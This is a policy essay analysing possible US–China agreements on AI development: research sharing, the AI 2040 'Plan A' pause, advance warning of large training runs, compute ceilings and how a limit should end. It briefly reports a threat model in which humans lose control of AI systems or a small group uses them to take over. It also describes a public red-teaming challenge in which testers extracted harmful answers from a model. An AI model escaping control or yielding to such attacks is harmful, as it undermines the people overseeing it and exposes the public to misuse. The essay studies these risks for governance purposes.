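In their model, two states do research over many rounds. Small advances bring immediate benefits, but some cause accidents that harm both states. The first to reach a major milestone wins a large prize. If the leader shares its results, the follower advances without repeating the leader's research or mistakes, and both have less reason to hurry.

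A leader's promise to share research with a follower is more credible than a promise to keep paying it to stop. Suppose the follower is six months behind and could still compete from as much as 12 months behind. If it stops its research in return for regular payments, it falls another month behind every month. After six months it is no longer a threat, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this and refuses the deal. A single large payment up front also fails, because the follower can take the money and race anyway. If the leader instead shares all its research once it is six months old, the gap stays at six months. The follower could still resume racing if the sharing stopped, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its promise.

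Whether a leader and a follower can agree depends partly on the size of the gap between them. When small advances bring little benefit, a leader can persuade a follower not to compete if the follower is far enough behind. When small advances bring more benefit and the final prize is large, Stafford and Trager find that the states avoid a race only if the follower is close enough to force the leader to bargain. In some cases the gap must be neither too small nor too large. This conflicts with the lead-first strategy, since a United States two years ahead might have no reason to share anything. In Gan's model, however, the leader needs a large enough gap to respond to cheating. A workable gap would have to satisfy both conditions, and neither model gives its length in months for the United States and China.

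The leader would need to know that the follower isn't doing the forbidden work, which a compute limit could make easier to verify, and the follower would need to know that the leader isn't keeping its best results back. Stafford and Trager show that the bargain can work even with imperfect monitoring, and suggest that a leader would find it hard to hide discoveries while selling products that use them. This is less reassuring now that a company can also profit from a secret advance by using it to build its next model, as Anthropic could with Mythos Preview before announcing it.

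The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been fairly successful. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, although alliances and security guarantees also helped. Critics of the treaty say that civilian assistance has spread knowledge useful for weapons. That danger is greater with AI, where the same training method may improve a medical model and a cyber weapon. Sharing efficient algorithms would also let the follower get more capability from each training run the limits allow. The leader could reduce the risk by sharing finished models for particular uses, or methods for making AI safer, instead of its latest training methods.

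Goldstein and Salib also expect China to reject permanent second place, which is what an arrangement that always kept it six months behind would mean. China joined the NPT as one of the five permitted nuclear powers, so it has no experience of the treaty from the follower's side. The offer might appeal more to countries that aren't trying to reach the frontier. For China to accept it, the delay would probably have to shrink over time.

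### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) proposes the most ambitious of these bargains. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, about a year before AI would have completely automated AI research. They delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. The group recommends this plan but doesn't expect it to happen. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

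Each country would control its own companies while the others verified what they did, with no world regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan. By the summary's estimate, about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion centre. The countries would also place their newest computers where the other side could reach and destroy them if the agreement collapsed.

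China has an obvious reason to sign, since its companies would learn the leaders' methods and reach the frontier. The United States would give up much more. The AI Futures Project argues that an American lead is worth less than it seems, and that the United States would be exchanging it for safety. It expects the winner of a race to be only slightly ahead and unwilling to slow down, and it thinks humans would then lose control of their AI systems. Even if the systems stayed obedient, it argues, a tiny group of people would control them and could take over the world.

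Publishing the research would also remove part of the inspection problem, because inspectors can't steal training methods that are already public. Model weights and military uses of AI would still need protection, though, and open research would help anyone with hidden chips.

The size of a hidden project is therefore one of the main disputes about the plan. In an online discussion, *additional research for plan a*, a critic suggests that a secret Chinese project could still make a breakthrough. The reply is that algorithms would spread to such a project but compute would not. For this reason, Plan A lets declared compute grow but slows progress in algorithms, so that the open projects stay ahead of any secret one. The discussion includes a figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for the chance of detection. At 50 percent utilisation, that many chips could complete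 a 5e26 FLOP training run in about eight days.

A hidden project of that size would be a disaster under a fixed ceiling such as the 1e24 FLOP in the MIRI draft, because it could exceed the ceiling in less than half an hour. Under Plan A, such a project would be tolerable only if the open projects had far more compute and were also safe. The growth in compute that shortens Gan's pause would do less harm here, provided it all took place in declared data centres and the threat to destroy them was credible. But a government that thought it was losing might be tempted to strike first, and a mistaken report of cheating could cost both countries hundreds of billions of dollars in equipment.

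Supporters of faster AI development reject the premise that superintelligence would destroy humanity, Semafor reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, replied that people can enjoy the growth AI brings only if they avoid the dangers. His reply will persuade only someone who already takes the dangers seriously. A president who thinks the threat is a hoax would see Plan A as giving away American technology, so the plan depends more than any of the other proposals on a change of mind about the risk.

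### Warning instead of a cap

Daley's article in War on the Rocks examines a less ambitious agreement, under which the United States and China could train whatever they liked but would have to declare every run above a set amount of compute in advance and allow monitoring of it. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly governed office would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong.

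This is easier to accept than a cap because neither country gives up a planned model. It would make each side less afraid that the other might suddenly reveal a huge advance, and so less tempted to launch a crash programme just in case. It would not be much easier to verify, because inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips and work out how large a training run was.

However, the country being watched would have less reason to cheat under a warning agreement than under a cap. A secret run under a cap can produce a model that the country could not legally train, while cheating on a warning agreement would only let it surprise the other side. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, with a 20 percent chance of success per round, cutting the gain from cheating from 20 to 8 lowers the detection rate needed for deterrence from 70 to 10 percent. Inspectors could therefore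 accept less access.

Whether a leader would sign depends on how long it expects its advantage to last. Suppose surprising the follower would be worth 1 point if the follower soon caught up, and secrecy carries a 50 percent chance of a false alarm that would lose the leader 3 points. Secrecy then gains 1 point and loses 1.5 on average, so the leader prefers to give warning. If the leader expects a decisive and lasting advantage worth 20 points, it prefers secrecy. Daley says a follower may welcome warning in that case, but the leader has no incentive to provide it. For the same reason, a government that shared Trump's belief that the winner takes everything might refuse even this modest agreement.

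Warning also doesn't remove the danger, because both countries could announce larger and larger runs, and an American announcement might push China to speed up. Daley claims only that warning could reduce the harm from surprise, not that it would prevent a race. Warning may be most useful as preparation for a limit. A duty to announce large runs would supplement the existing incident channel with reports that each government could check against satellite images and chip records. If the reports proved reliable, negotiators could later turn the reporting threshold into a ceiling.

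### How should a limit end?

Both a follower that fears permanent second place and a leader that fears losing its advantage will want to know when a limit ends. Finke separates conditions that raise a compute limit from conditions that end the agreement. He judges each by how well it tracks the real danger, whether the parties could check it, how much freedom it leaves them and whether earlier treaties have used it. The table gives his ratings on the first two criteria. He doesn't say which side each condition favours, so the last column is an inference from the condition's likely effect on chips, models and methods.

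| Condition | Tracks the danger | Can be checked | Tends to suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit stays until all agree to change it | Medium | High | The leader under a freeze, the follower under a fixed ceiling |
| A fixed date | Low | High | The side that will have gained most in chips by then |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | The side that expects to do better outside |
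| No AI incidents for a set time | Medium | High | The side that wants the limit to last |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | The follower |
| Enough progress in safety and resilience | High | Medium | The leader |
| Conditions to be settled later | Not rated | Not rated | Neither at first |

A leader would have good reason to favour a test of safety progress. It has more compute for safety research and more advanced models to study, so it would probably meet the standard first. Finke considers this kind of condition the most accurate but harder to check than a date. A panel of experts could decide when AI development is safe enough, but governments may weigh the risks differently and resent the panel's power over them. A follower might also suspect the panel would approve whatever the leader's laboratories had just achieved.

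A narrower test would be easier to check. The parties could, for instance, require a model above a certain level of capability to produce nothing harmful while paid testers attacked it for a fixed time. Finke describes a real system that came close to meeting this standard. In some 3,000 hours of testing, no single tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The result would therefore depend heavily on who did the testing and for how long, and both sides would want to choose the testers.

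If the limit could be loosened only after a period without AI incidents, a country that wanted to keep it would have a reason to cause an incident or exaggerate one. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. The parties would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count. A period without incidents under the limit would also be weak evidence of what would happen once developers could train much larger models.

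A joint project would suit the follower because it would give the follower a share in frontier work. Finke warns that the project might become more powerful than any one member, and that a country whose participation was required could keep the limit in force by refusing to join. A leader with a large advantage would have the most reason to refuse.

The size of each increase in the compute ceiling also matters. In the earlier example, the leader can train at 1e27 FLOP and the follower at 1e26. Raising the ceiling from 1e25 to 1e26 would let both train at the new limit. A further increase to 1e27 would help only the leader and restore its full advantage. The follower should therefore ask for small increases that its stock of chips can keep up with, while the leader would want a few large ones.

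Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties still couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The ozone agreements offer a partial precedent, because governments first promised to study the problem and settled the cuts later. AI develops much faster, so Finke would have the compute limit apply from the start.

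Over a five-year term, a ceiling of 1e25 FLOP could cut the leader's advantage in the worked example to 2 to 1, so the leader would probably ask for a shorter term or a falling ceiling. Five years is also about three times as long as the pause in Gan's main example could last, so the parties would need to stop compute from growing, find cheaper monitoring or rely on threats like those in Plan A.

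Countries could leave early with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took that long to build. The clause is mainly for cases where a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete, and he would drop it if every country that could do so joined. By comparison, the naval treaty of 1922 allowed no withdrawal for about 14 years and then required two years' notice. Four months would protect the leader better than the follower. If China announced that it was leaving, it might still need a year to catch up. If the United States left, it would resume in the lead, and China could do little in four months except prepare its data centres.

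Either country might also use the final year to prepare for a race. If developers think the limit will expire, Finke expects them to build up resources in advance, which would make the last months the hardest to police. A cap on chips that lasted beyond the training limit would reduce this danger, but the side with fewer chips would probably object.

Much would then depend on what happens if renewal talks fail. Under Finke's terms the agreement ends unless the parties extend it, so deadlock favours the country that expects more from an open race, which would usually be the leader if it had ten times as many chips. If a fixed limit instead stayed in force until both agreed to lift it, a follower gaining ground under it could refuse to agree. Negotiators could compromise by letting the limit rise a little each year during a deadlock, at a rate they had set before anyone knew who would benefit.
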